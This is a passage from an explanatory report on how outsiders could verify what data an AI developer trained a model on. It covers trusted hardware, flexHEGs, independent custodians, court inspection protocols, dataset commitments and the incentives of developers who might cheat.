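SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD plans to fix the weakness behind TEE.fail. Both companies regard physical attacks of this kind as outside what their products are designed to resist. A verifier therefore can't expect a software update to solve the problem.

The attestation is still useful if the developer can't physically access the machines. A developer who rents servers controls only the software, and the hardware is meant to withstand software attacks. A physical attack would require help from the cloud company or one of its employees. If the developer owns the servers, someone else has to control access to the building. Otherwise, the attestation shows only that either the run took place as stated or somebody tampered with a machine.

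### Hardware designed for verification

Some researchers want to build hardware that resists tampering by its owner. The best-known proposal is *flexible hardware-enabled guarantees*, or flexHEGs. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor. All data and instructions would pass through the guarantee processor, which could also inspect part of the AI chip's internal state. It could then sign statements about what the AI chip had done, or block certain uses.

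To support a claim about training data, the guarantee processor could hash the batches going in and the weights coming out. It would do a similar job to the proposed network recorder, but from inside the enclosure. If each chip had its own guarantee processor, it could also monitor traffic that never reaches the cables between machines.

According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the guarantee processor would need a reliable clock, a secure source of random numbers, and enough speed to keep up with the checks. It would also have to withstand cyberattacks and any physical attack that gets through the enclosure. The paper suggests placing the processor close to fragile components or tamper sensors, so that an intruder would find it hard to reach without breaking something.

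In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) doubt that existing commercial security chips would be good enough for agreements between rival countries, because manufacturers design these chips for lower stakes and rush to release them. Aarne and Petrie would prefer an open design that the countries develop or review together. If the countries couldn't agree on one, each side could supply its own guarantee processor, and the device would lock itself whenever the two processors gave different results.

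Someone could also tamper with the devices during manufacture. Aarne and Petrie suggest that inspectors examine a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in every 1,000. If n devices are compromised, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

The chance that sampling catches at least one compromised device is about 63% if 1,000 are compromised, but only 0.1% if one is. A single compromised device could be enough to make a claim about training data false, because it could feed the effects of undeclared records into an update that all the other devices share. Sampling would therefore have to be combined with factory supervision and secure transport, which Aarne and Petrie also recommend.

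FlexHEGs were still a proposal in 2025. Aarne and Petrie think the first versions may be improvised additions to particular chips. They think a basic international system could grow fairly quickly, but that a very high level of assurance would take longer.

Even a perfect flexHEG can only attest to its own work, so a developer could train on ordinary chips in a secret data centre without any flexHEG recording it. Aarne and Petrie therefore call for a register of chip factories, AI chips and data centres, and expect national intelligence agencies to look for unregistered ones.

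How much this limit matters depends on the claim. Suppose a developer says the model with a certain hash was trained only on a certain dataset. Computers elsewhere then matter only if something they produced entered the run, and a properly measured run would include the hash of anything that did. If the developer instead says it has never trained any model on a certain dataset, the claim covers every chip it can use, so attestations from one data centre can't support it.

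## What can an independent custodian guarantee?

An independent custodian holds the data, the training transcript or the computing cluster, and reports what it finds to the verifier. It should have less reason to lie than the developer, and its report doesn't depend on a signing key that the developer could steal from a chip. How well the report supports the training claim depends on what the custodian controls.

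In the two-batch model, the declared batches (4, 8) and (3, 7) bring the weight from 0 to 4. Suppose the developer then trains on the undeclared batch (9, 11), which brings the weight to 7, and releases that model while declaring only the first four records.

| What the custodian controls | What it can confirm | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the dataset | The committed records are 4, 8, 3 and 7 | Train on (9, 11) at any time |
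| The dataset and the training transcript | The declared data account for the steps it repeats, and the transcript ends at the released weights | Hide (9, 11) in a step that the custodian doesn't repeat |
| The only route by which data enters the cluster | Only the declared files went in | Use a route that the custodian overlooked |
| The cluster itself | Which program ran, on which files, and which weights came out | Hide data in the program or the initial weights |

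### A copy of the dataset

The least demanding arrangement is data escrow, in which the developer deposits a copy of the dataset with the custodian. The custodian recomputes the Merkle root and compares it with the published commitment. Storage costs little, because at four bytes per token, the 400 billion tokens used to train Gensyn's OPEN-1B take up 1.6 terabytes, which fits on one disk.

Escrow preserves the data as evidence, which matters because nobody can open a commitment or recover the data from its hash once every copy is gone. Escrow also lets someone other than the developer search the data. For example, if a model reproduces a long passage from a novel, the custodian can check whether any committed document contains the passage while keeping the dataset secret.

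The custodian learns nothing about the model. It would give the same report on the records 4, 8, 3 and 7 whether the released weight was 4 or 7.

### Inspection in the copyright cases

In US copyright suits, the developer has usually kept the data and let the other side inspect it on site. In 2024, authors suing OpenAI agreed to inspect its training data at the company's San Francisco office, on a secured computer without internet or network access. According to Advanced Television's *OpenAI has to open training data* (2024), reviewers had to show identification and sign a non-disclosure agreement and a visitors' log. They could take notes but not copy data into them. A federal magistrate judge in California adopted the protocol, according to Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024).

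The lawyers in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, another suit by authors, agreed on a similar protocol in February 2025. Gillotte and Nath (2025), in *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order Regarding Training Data and Source Code Inspection*, signed for Anthropic and the authors respectively. The main terms were:

- Anthropic puts the training data and source code on a computer without internet access, in a secure room at its San Francisco office or another place it chooses.
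- A file on the computer lists the training data and briefly describes the layout and format.
- The computer has the programming language Python and four packages for analysing data and text, and Anthropic installs other tools that the inspectors reasonably request.
- Inspectors come during office hours, normally with five business days' notice, and can't bring phones or other recording devices.
- Inspectors who want to take away part of the data must ask Anthropic, which has five business days to supply a copy or object.

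This protocol gives inspectors no way to connect the files with a model. It doesn't cover checkpoints, released weights or repeating any of the training, and the two sides negotiate which data the inspectors see. The source code may show which files a training program was written to read, but the inspectors would need Anthropic's internal records or its employees' testimony to find out which files it actually read.

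In the settlement that ended the case, Anthropic certifies that it did not use LibGen or PiLiMi, two collections of pirated books, in any commercial model, according to Lieff Cabraser's *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025), a notice from one of the plaintiffs' law firms. The National Law Review reports that Anthropic must also destroy the files it downloaded from them and any copies, subject to some duties to preserve evidence. A custodian could keep the files' hashes and later check whether any of the files appeared in another dataset. But it would miss a book if someone had cleaned or reformatted the text, and it couldn't tell from the hashes which models had trained on the files.

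In their suit against OpenAI, the New York Times and other publishers filed a motion in July 2026 that asks the court to punish OpenAI for its conduct and describes how they inspected its training data. OpenAI disputes their account. According to the publishers (News Plaintiffs, 2026), OpenAI told the court in September 2024 that it had no tools to search its training datasets efficiently, so they had to search the data themselves, on laptops that OpenAI provided in a single room in San Francisco. They say that they had nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week and that OpenAI's engineers later erased all their programs and search results from one of the machines. They then spent another three months negotiating searches for OpenAI to run.

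The publishers now accuse OpenAI in court of hiding that it had searched for their articles before any of them sued, as CNA's *New York Times-led group asks court to sanction OpenAI* reports. *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (Moreno, 2026) reports that OpenAI denies misrepresenting its ability to search. In MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026), the company defends the "hundreds of hours and millions of dollars" it spent on the process.

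Whichever side is right, the publishers depended on OpenAI for the machines, the software and an honest account of what it could search. A custodian with its own copy of the data could have run the searches without OpenAI's help, but it would still have depended on OpenAI to deposit all the relevant files. OpenAI had offered to show the pretraining data "that it locates after a reasonable search", so it also decided where to look.

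The dispute also shows a risk of sampling records that the developer holds. The publishers were to receive a random sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations. They say OpenAI replaced over a million of the selected conversations because it had deleted the originals, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. The sample contained user conversations, not training data, but a verifier sampling training records would have the same problem if the developer could replace missing ones. According to the motion, a separate group of plaintiffs plans to accuse OpenAI of destroying data related to books.

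A court can also order the developer to hand over a copy, but then someone has to protect it. Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025) describes a court that ordered the production of training data and required the parties to file, under seal, an updated security protocol to guard the dataset against cyber breaches.

### The dataset and the training transcript

With the transcript as well as the data, the custodian can retrain segments of the run and check that the last checkpoint matches the released weights. In the two-batch model, a transcript that ends at 7 must contain a step that training on the declared data doesn't reproduce.

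Developers should deposit each checkpoint as soon as they save it, so that they can't rework the transcript later or claim to have lost part of it. Publishing a hash of each checkpoint would also prevent later changes, but the custodian can't retrain from a hash. Storing the checkpoints costs more than storing the data. For Llama 3.1 405B, the weights at 100 checkpoints would take up about 81 terabytes, and the optimizer states would add to that.

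A developer may not want to give any outsider its data, code and weights. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a way around this for countries that want to check each other's training runs. It uses a mutually trusted data centre, meaning one that all sides believe is secure enough not to leak what they put into it:

1. The developer keeps a registry of each run, including the checkpoints, data, settings and random seed, and encrypts it.
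2. The developer sends the transcript to the trusted data centre, the only place where anyone may decrypt it.
3. Computers there rerun small segments and compare the results with the checkpoints.
4. The data centre reports only whether the declared run was correct.

The data centre could answer other questions in the same way, such as questions about the model's architecture. To check a dataset commitment, its computers would also have to confirm that each record in the rerun segments has a Merkle path to the published root.

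Scher and Thiergart call this approach zero-knowledge in principle, but in a zero-knowledge proof the data never leave the developer, and mathematics protects them. Here the developer sends its files to a facility and relies on the security there. The answers also reveal something about the dataset. A verifier who could ask whether it contained each of a million documents could work out much of its contents, so the two sides would have to agree on the questions beforehand.

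Scher and Thiergart give rough estimates of how feasible each part is and how long it would take to develop:

| Mechanism | Feasibility | Development time |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a registry of training transcripts | High | Under 1 year |
| Rerunning segments in a trusted data centre | Medium | 1–5 years |
| Checking that the same model appears in training, evaluation and deployment, using trusted execution environments | Medium | 1–4 years |

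These estimates date from November 2024, so the range for rerunning segments runs from late 2025 to late 2029. The main obstacle is security, because the files would include the developer's code and weights. The data centre would need either new AI hardware or very strict protection. In some of the situations Scher and Thiergart consider, governments would guard the code and weights as closely as the locations of their nuclear weapons. A national regulator checking a company would face a less capable opponent. Scher and Thiergart say many of their mechanisms could also work for domestic rules, but leave a detailed analysis to future work.

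A year later, the trusted data centre still had to be built. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists building small computing clusters that both sides can physically secure as an open challenge. It also calls for tests to detect code and data that a developer has designed to fool a partial rerun.

A small cluster can repeat only a small part of a large run. Suppose the original training took 100 days and the trusted cluster has 1% as many chips. At the same speed per chip, rerunning a fraction f of the training would take

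100 × f / 0.01 = 10,000 × f days

In the GPT-2 experiment, two segments made up 11% of the run. Rerunning that share of this run would take about three years, while rerunning 0.1% would take ten days. In a run of 18,000 steps, 0.1% is 18 steps. A custodian that picked 18 steps at random would have about an 85% chance of including one with undeclared data if 10% of the steps had any, but only a 17% chance if 1% did. The small cluster would also have to reproduce the large one's arithmetic closely. Gensyn's software can reproduce it exactly, but it made training several times slower.

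### The route by which data enters

A custodian can also control what the cluster reads, without repeating any of the training. In this arrangement, called supervised data entry, the cluster starts with empty disks and can receive files only from a storage server that the custodian runs. The custodian hashes each file and checks the hash against the commitment before letting the file through. Records 9 and 11 have no Merkle path to the published root, so the custodian keeps them out.

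This supports the words "and nothing else" in the training claim. It doesn't show that the program used every file that came in, so a developer could load the whole dataset and train on half of it. That would matter to a customer who had paid for a model trained on all of it, but not to a publisher who only wanted to know that the model had not been trained on its books.

The custodian has to watch every input that a hardware attestation would have to cover, as well as software updates and any memory stick an engineer might carry in. The 25 million tokens of GitHub code that Choi and colleagues added to one segment would take up only about 100 megabytes, small enough to fit on a memory stick.

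Slowing down the cluster's connections doesn't solve the problem. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups of perhaps 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry the text that a finished model reads and writes, but not the gradients that many groups would have to exchange in a large training run. But a training corpus is also text, and at one megabit per second, the 100 megabytes of code would get through in 13 minutes.

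In reinforcement learning, the custodian can store web pages and human ratings as they arrive, but it can't compare them with a commitment made before the run.

Finally, the custodian has to hash the weights when they leave the cluster, so that somebody can compare the hash with the released model.

### The whole cluster

A custodian that controls the whole cluster starts the training program itself. The developer sends its code and data, and the custodian returns the finished weights and publishes their hash. The developer's engineers can't connect a disk or start a second program. Because the custodian runs the code itself, it also avoids a problem that Scher and Thiergart raise about visiting inspectors, who can't easily be sure that the code they are reading is the code that runs.

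This arrangement needs no new technology. Scher and Thiergart likewise say that the more access a developer gives inspectors, such as letting them read all the code on a cluster, the less the inspectors need special hardware. In exchange, the developer gives up some secrecy and convenience. Long training runs often stop because of faults, and engineers may want to change the settings halfway through. The custodian would have to review and record every change.

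Even this custodian has to check the training program for hidden documents, and it needs separate evidence about the initial weights unless it generates them itself.

A custodian who controls the building but isn't allowed to read the code can still do what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. The custodian adds up the work that the declared runs needed and compares the total with what the chips could have done in that time. In the two-batch model, the declared run has two steps, so a third step would show up as unexplained work.

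On real clusters, the totals are less exact. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a run that should need 10²⁵ operations may use 1.5 × 10²⁵. A developer could claim to have repeated calculations when it hadn't, and use the difference to train on 50% more data. Baker and colleagues suggest estimating the chips' activity with sensors such as power meters. They consider predicting a given program's efficiency and power use an open problem.

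The custodian also can't see what happens on clusters it doesn't know about. Baker and colleagues treat finding these clusters as a separate task from checking the known ones. Scher and Thiergart think governments would do better to track AI chips than to look for secret data centres, partly because a developer may be able to spread one training run over many small sites. If the claim is about a single released model, the custodian can avoid this search by comparing the released weights with the ones that left its cluster.

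### What custody costs and whom it requires people to trust

Inspection takes a lot of skilled labor. The publishers suing OpenAI say their lawyers and experts spent hundreds of hours on work that more openness would have made unnecessary, including many trips across the country to the inspection room. OpenMined, which develops software for studying private data, describes on-site access as expensive and limited to the time researchers can spend there. It proposes letting outsiders evaluate the data remotely. Remote searches could make data escrow cheaper, but supervising data entry or running a cluster requires staff on site throughout training.

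The developer has to trust the custodian with its secrets. A custodian that served several developers would hold all their datasets, and perhaps their weights, which would make it an attractive target for thieves. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without enough restraint could expose sensitive information, hinder innovation and concentrate power. They would therefore limit verification to very large projects, which use thousands of AI chips for several months.

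The verifier has to trust the custodian's report. If the developer chooses the custodian and pays its fees, the custodian may lose a client by reporting a problem. A company that rents computers to developers already controls their clusters and would be a convenient custodian, but its largest customers may be the ones it has to check. A regulator could weaken the incentive to hide problems by choosing the custodian and paying it from a fund that all developers contribute to.

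Another answer is to use several custodians, but this makes leaks more likely. Suppose that each custodian has a 5% chance of covering up for the developer and a 5% chance of leaking its files, and that each acts independently. If two custodians both have to approve the report, the chances are

```
Both cover up for the developer:  0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%
At least one leaks the files:     1 − 0.95² = 9.75%
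```

A second custodian makes a cover-up twenty times less likely but nearly doubles the risk of a leak. The developer could reduce that risk by encrypting the stored copy and dividing the key between the custodians, though the custodians would still have to decrypt it together at least once to check that it matched the commitment. The lower chance of a cover-up depends on the custodians being independent. If the same developer pays them both, they have the same reason to keep quiet. They will also miss the same hidden documents if neither has the expertise to read a training program.

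The law could also make the custodian pay damages for a false report, even if it had merely failed to notice the error. This would give it a reason to be careful as well as honest. But liability works only if somebody is likely to discover the error, and an undeclared batch may leave no trace that an outsider can find.

An employee may be the only person able to report training on data outside the committed dataset. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and staff interviews to be effective, and note that both have strong precedents. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how well whistleblower programmes would work, because that depends on how many people take part in the deception and how loyal they are. Training for months on a large pirated library would probably involve many employees, any of whom could report it, but an engineer who adds 100 megabytes from a memory stick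 may not need to tell anyone.

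## What is a commitment worth as evidence when nothing else is proved?

Suppose a developer publishes a dataset commitment and says that its model was trained only on the committed data, but offers no proof, attestation or audit linking the model to that data. The commitment is evidence for this claim if honest developers are more likely than dishonest ones to publish one, but it doesn't prove the claim.

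### How far publication should change a verifier's mind

Take a verifier who thinks, before seeing any commitment, that a developer has an 80% chance of being honest. Suppose that 90% of honest developers would publish a commitment and 70% of dishonest ones would. Out of 100 developers, 80 are honest and 72 of those publish, while 20 are dishonest and 14 of those publish. The chance that a developer who publishes is honest is therefore

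72 / (72 + 14) ≈ 84%

If only 30% of dishonest developers would publish, the 14 becomes 6 and the answer rises to about 92%. These rates are illustrations, not measurements. The same calculation shows what the verifier should think of a developer who publishes nothing:

| Dishonest developers who would publish | Belief in honesty after a commitment | Belief in honesty after silence |
|---|---|---|
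| 90% | 80% | 80% |
| 70% | 84% | 57% |
| 30% | 92% | 36% |
| 5% | 99% | 30% |

In the first row, both kinds of developer publish equally often, so the verifier learns nothing.

Not publishing a commitment is suspicious only if honest developers usually publish one. If 2% of honest developers and 1% of dishonest ones did, seeing a commitment would raise the verifier's belief that a developer is honest from 80% to 89%, but seeing none would lower it only to just under 80%.

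A claim can also be false by mistake. A developer who started from another company's model may not know what that company trained it on, and would publish a commitment as readily as a developer whose claim is true. Suppose that out of 100 claims, 80 are true, 10 are mistakes and 10 are lies. If developers publish commitments for 90% of the true claims, 90% of the mistakes and 30% of the lies, the chance that a claim with a commitment is true is 72 / (72 + 9 + 3), or about 86%.

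### What the developer can no longer do

A developer who merely writes "we trained only on licensed text" can decide later which text it meant. Once the developer has signed a commitment to a dataset and put it in a public log, it can't swap in a different dataset later. It can't show one dataset to a copyright auditor and another to a privacy regulator, since both would check the files against the same commitment. It also can't backdate the commitment, as long as someone else controls the log's dates.

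Auditors need to know that they all have the same root. The log has to be public because a developer could otherwise send each auditor a different root in private. The log's operator must also be honest. Spoczynski and colleagues trust the operator in their framework, but they expect some producers to omit or misstate what went into a model.

The signed entry should also state a claim that somebody could contradict. A developer who published only the dataset's root could later say that it belonged to a different model. A useful entry would give the hash of the finished weights, the dataset's root and number of records, and the source of the initial weights, and would state that the developer used no other data. If the developer later signed a second entry naming a different dataset for the same weights, anyone reading the log could spot the conflict.

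A commitment made after training is weaker evidence, because the developer may already have removed the texts most likely to cause trouble, which makes a false commitment safer to publish. If 30% of dishonest developers would commit before training but 70% afterwards, an early commitment would be worth the 92% in the table and a late one only the 84%. Timing is easy to overlook. Luck and colleagues found that most of the certification schemes they examined either didn't state when the developer would see the audit data or trusted the developer's dataset or model.

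### How a fixed claim makes a lie easier to expose

Suppose a developer commits to the records 4, 8, 3 and 7 but also trains on 9 and 11, and someone leaks a log that lists 9. The commitment prevents the developer from adding 9 to its declared data and claiming it was there all along, because adding it would change the root.

A developer who claims to have used only licensed text is in a similar position if it trained on a pirated novel. Either the committed dataset includes the novel and isn't fully licensed, or it omits the novel and is incomplete. Evidence of the training could come from an employee's testimony, documents disclosed in a lawsuit, or a long passage that the model reproduces. Each has weaknesses, since a leaked log may be forged and a passage may have reached the model through a quotation, but the developer can no longer respond by redefining the dataset.

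To use such evidence, someone has to establish whether the disputed record is in the dataset. The developer has to open the dataset, prove that the record is absent, or publish a hash of every record at the start so that anyone can search for a known file. Including secret random values in the hashes would prevent this search, which would protect dishonest developers as well as honest ones.

*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) describes how a developer could open its public commitment for a regulator to check, but cryptography can't force the developer to do so. A court can order the developer to produce the data in a lawsuit, as courts have done in copyright cases. A regulator can demand the data if the law gives it that power, and a customer can if its contract includes a right to audit, but a journalist or an ordinary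 user can only ask.

A developer asked to open its commitment may answer that it no longer has the data. It may never have had any, and nobody could tell, because an unopened Merkle root looks like a random string of the same length. A law or contract that relies on commitments should therefore treat a failure to open one as a breach.

Opening the files may not show whether the developer had permission to use them. According to *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026), a later audit is far easier if the dataset records where each item came from and on what terms, but large-scale collection from the web often strips out this information. Developers should attach the source and terms to each record before hashing. An auditor would then know which source and licence the developer had claimed at the time, and could ask the supposed source.

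A commitment can also become stronger evidence over time. If 40% of dishonest developers would be exposed within five years, then five years without a contradiction should raise the verifier's belief in the claim from 84% to 90%. If nobody can get the commitment opened and the chance of exposure is only 5%, the same five years leave the belief at 84%.

### Developers who weigh the risk of exposure

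Cryptographers have traditionally designed protocols to withstand either a semi-honest opponent, who follows the rules but tries to learn other people's secrets, or a malicious one, who may do anything. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell (2007) added the covert adversary, who is willing to cheat but doesn't want to be caught. They thought this described many companies and governments, for which exposure would be too embarrassing, as well as someone who would rig the election for president of a country club.

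Under their definition, a protocol has a deterrence factor of ε if it detects any attempt to cheat with a probability of at least ε. In their basic protocol, one party prepares two encrypted copies of a computation, and the other opens one at random to check it. This gives an ε of 1/2, and ten copies give 9/10. Some attempts will still succeed, but this weaker kind of security takes much less computation than protection against a malicious opponent.

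Choi and colleagues apply the idea to training data. They assume that a developer will report a false dataset only if it believes it will very probably escape detection, and they design tests to make that unlikely.

A bare commitment includes no test for cheating. Aumann and Lindell considered a definition under which cheating only had to leave traces in the messages, but rejected it because the honest parties might have no practical way to find them. They instead require the protocol itself to detect cheating. By that standard, a bare commitment has a deterrence factor of zero against data addition, and the developer's only risk is from leaks, witnesses and lawsuits.

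That risk may still be enough to deter some developers. Let G be the gain from cheating, p the chance of exposure, and L the penalty. If an exposed developer loses the gain as well as paying the penalty, cheating pays when

(1 − p)G > pL, which is the same as p < G / (G + L)

Suppose that using pirated books would save a developer $50 million, and that exposure would cost it those savings plus $200 million in damages and lost business. Cheating then pays if the chance of exposure is below 50/250, or 20%. If the developer makes only an ordinary public statement and the chance is 10%, it can expect to gain

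0.9 × $50 million − 0.1 × $200 million = $25 million

If a commitment raises the chance of exposure to 25%, a dishonest developer's expected loss rises to $62.5 million. Publishing the commitment would therefore cost that developer $37.5 million on average, while an honest developer would pay only for hashing and storage. A dishonest developer would publish only if the commitment brought in more than $37.5 million of extra business, so dishonest developers may publish less often than honest ones. If the commitment raised the chance of exposure by only one percentage point, it would cost a dishonest developer $2.5 million, and many more would publish.

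If the law required every developer to publish a commitment, publication would no longer help a verifier tell honest developers from dishonest ones. The requirement could still deter cheating, since a developer in this example no longer gains by lying once the chance of exposure reaches 25%.

The penalty deters only a developer with enough to lose. A start-up close to bankruptcy may have only $20 million to lose, and with the same $50 million gain it would cheat unless the chance of exposure were above 71%. Faust, Hazay and colleagues (2021) observe in *Financially Backed Covert Security* that the covert model works well when the parties are known and care about their reputation. They add financial penalties for other cases. Someone who uploads a model under a false name has almost nothing to lose, so their bare commitment is worth very little as evidence.

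*OVIG* applies the same reasoning to companies that train models for customers. The training company puts down a deposit and loses part of it if a random audit fails. Honest training is more profitable when

(p − η)(R + L) > S + (1 − p)V

η is the chance that the audit wrongly fails an honest company, R is the payment for the job, L is the part of the deposit at risk, S is the computing cost saved by cheating, and V is any private benefit from getting away with it. Suppose the payment is $100,000, the savings are $40,000, the private benefit is $60,000, and η is 0.5%, the value *OVIG* uses. The company must then risk more than about $351,000 if the audit detects cheating 20% of the time, or more than about $6.5 million if it detects cheating 2% of the time. If the audit caught cheats less often than it wrongly failed honest companies, no deposit would be large enough.

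A bare commitment comes with no deposit or random audit, so the penalty has to come from courts, regulators and customers, who will need convincing evidence. *Calling Out Cheaters*, a 2012 extension of Aumann and Lindell's work, points out that a party who detects cheating in the original model can't prove it to a judge. The extension gives that party a certificate to publish as proof.

A signed commitment can make some lies provable to third parties. If the committed dataset contains a pirated novel, anyone can verify this by checking the novel and its Merkle path against the developer's signed commitment. Exposing data addition is harder because it requires both proof that a record is absent from the committed dataset and evidence that the developer trained on it.

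### What existing signatures cover

Companies already sign models and publish lists of file hashes. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common format from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. The publisher lists the hash of every file in a release and signs the list, called a manifest. Recipients can then check who published the files and whether anyone has changed them since. A manifest can include datasets as well as weights, but this shows only that the publisher signed them together, not that it trained the model on those datasets. Maruseac and colleagues list information about training data sources as a future addition.

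Sigstore, an open-source signing project, announced version 1.0 of software for signing models in *Taming the Wild West of ML*. Sigstore relies on a transparency log, where a developer could publish a dataset commitment for every auditor to see.

Nvidia has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC Catalog since March 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. It signs them just before publication, and therefore after training. Llama 3.1, which Meta trained, has a "Signed" badge. Nvidia's signature can confirm that Nvidia published those files, but it is no evidence of what data Meta used. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* likewise says only that Nvidia published the model and that nobody has tampered with it.

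*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) comes closer to a commitment about training data. The developer signs a record containing the dataset's Merkle root, the number of documents and tokens, and the types of licence. It then signs another record containing the hash of the weights and the hash of the dataset record. Further records extend the chain to each answer the model gives. Sharif submitted the proposal to the IETF as an individual draft, so it isn't a standard.

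Sharif describes the result as an "unbroken chain of cryptographic evidence", but none of the verifier's steps checks the training. If a developer also trained on undeclared data, every signature and hash would still be correct.

A talk at SciPy (2025), a conference on scientific software, proposed extending signed manifests to datasets, so that users could look up which ones a developer had used to train a model. If a dataset later turned out to be poisoned, this would help a company find every model whose makers had declared it, but not models whose makers had used it without declaring it.

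### The risk of false assurance

Critics of bare commitments can object that people will mistake them for proof. In the first example, 14 of the 86 developers who published a commitment were dishonest, so someone who trusted all 86 would be wrong about roughly one in six of them.

Technical language makes this mistake easier. Sharif's format has a field where the developer states that all its data are licensed. The signature shows who made that statement, but a reader may assume that somebody checked it. Google (2025) writes that signing a model during training and verifying it at every later step guarantees that users can trust it, "assuming the training infrastructure is trustworthy and not compromised". When the developer is under suspicion, the verifier needs to check that assumption.

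The best argument for commitments is that they take little effort and make a later audit possible. A regulator that gains the power to audit models in 2029 will have a much better chance of checking a model from 2026 if the developer committed to the training data that year.

This reply assumes that the developer keeps the data and, for an audit by retraining, the checkpoints and code. If the developer does, a bare commitment is worth having, provided the developer says alongside it that nobody has checked the training. The objection is much stronger against a law that accepts a bare commitment as compliance, because developers would then have little reason to pay for anything better.

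### Releasing everything

A developer can avoid the question of who may compel an opening by publishing the dataset, code and checkpoints. EleutherAI, which developed the Pythia models, published their checkpoints and data order, so Choi and colleagues could run their memorisation test on Pythia models of three sizes without a court order or the developer's help. The results matched EleutherAI's account of its data, and the pattern was clearer in the model with 1 billion parameters than in the one with 70 million.

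Publishing the files only gives outsiders the opportunity to look for undeclared data. To do so, they would have to repeat parts of the training. Liu and Sharma consider it impractical to expect readers to reproduce training runs, partly because of the computing power required.

Their alternative is a public leaderboard where developers post certified records of their training runs. Producing the record made training a 2-billion-parameter model take up to 19% longer. If the developer releases the data and the model, others can check whether a particular data record was used. If it releases only the weights, the system is meant to show at least that the test questions weren't in the training data. The practical version runs a protected program on the developer's own machine, and Liu and Sharma assume that the developer can't forge or alter what that program does.

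A full release is probably stronger evidence of honesty than a bare commitment, even if nobody has repeated the training yet, because a dishonest developer can't control who examines the files. But many honest developers can't publish their data, because it is private or their licences forbid it. If only 10% of honest developers and 0.5% of dishonest ones would release everything, a verifier who was initially 80% confident that a developer was honest should be about 99% confident after a full release, and still about 78% confident without one.
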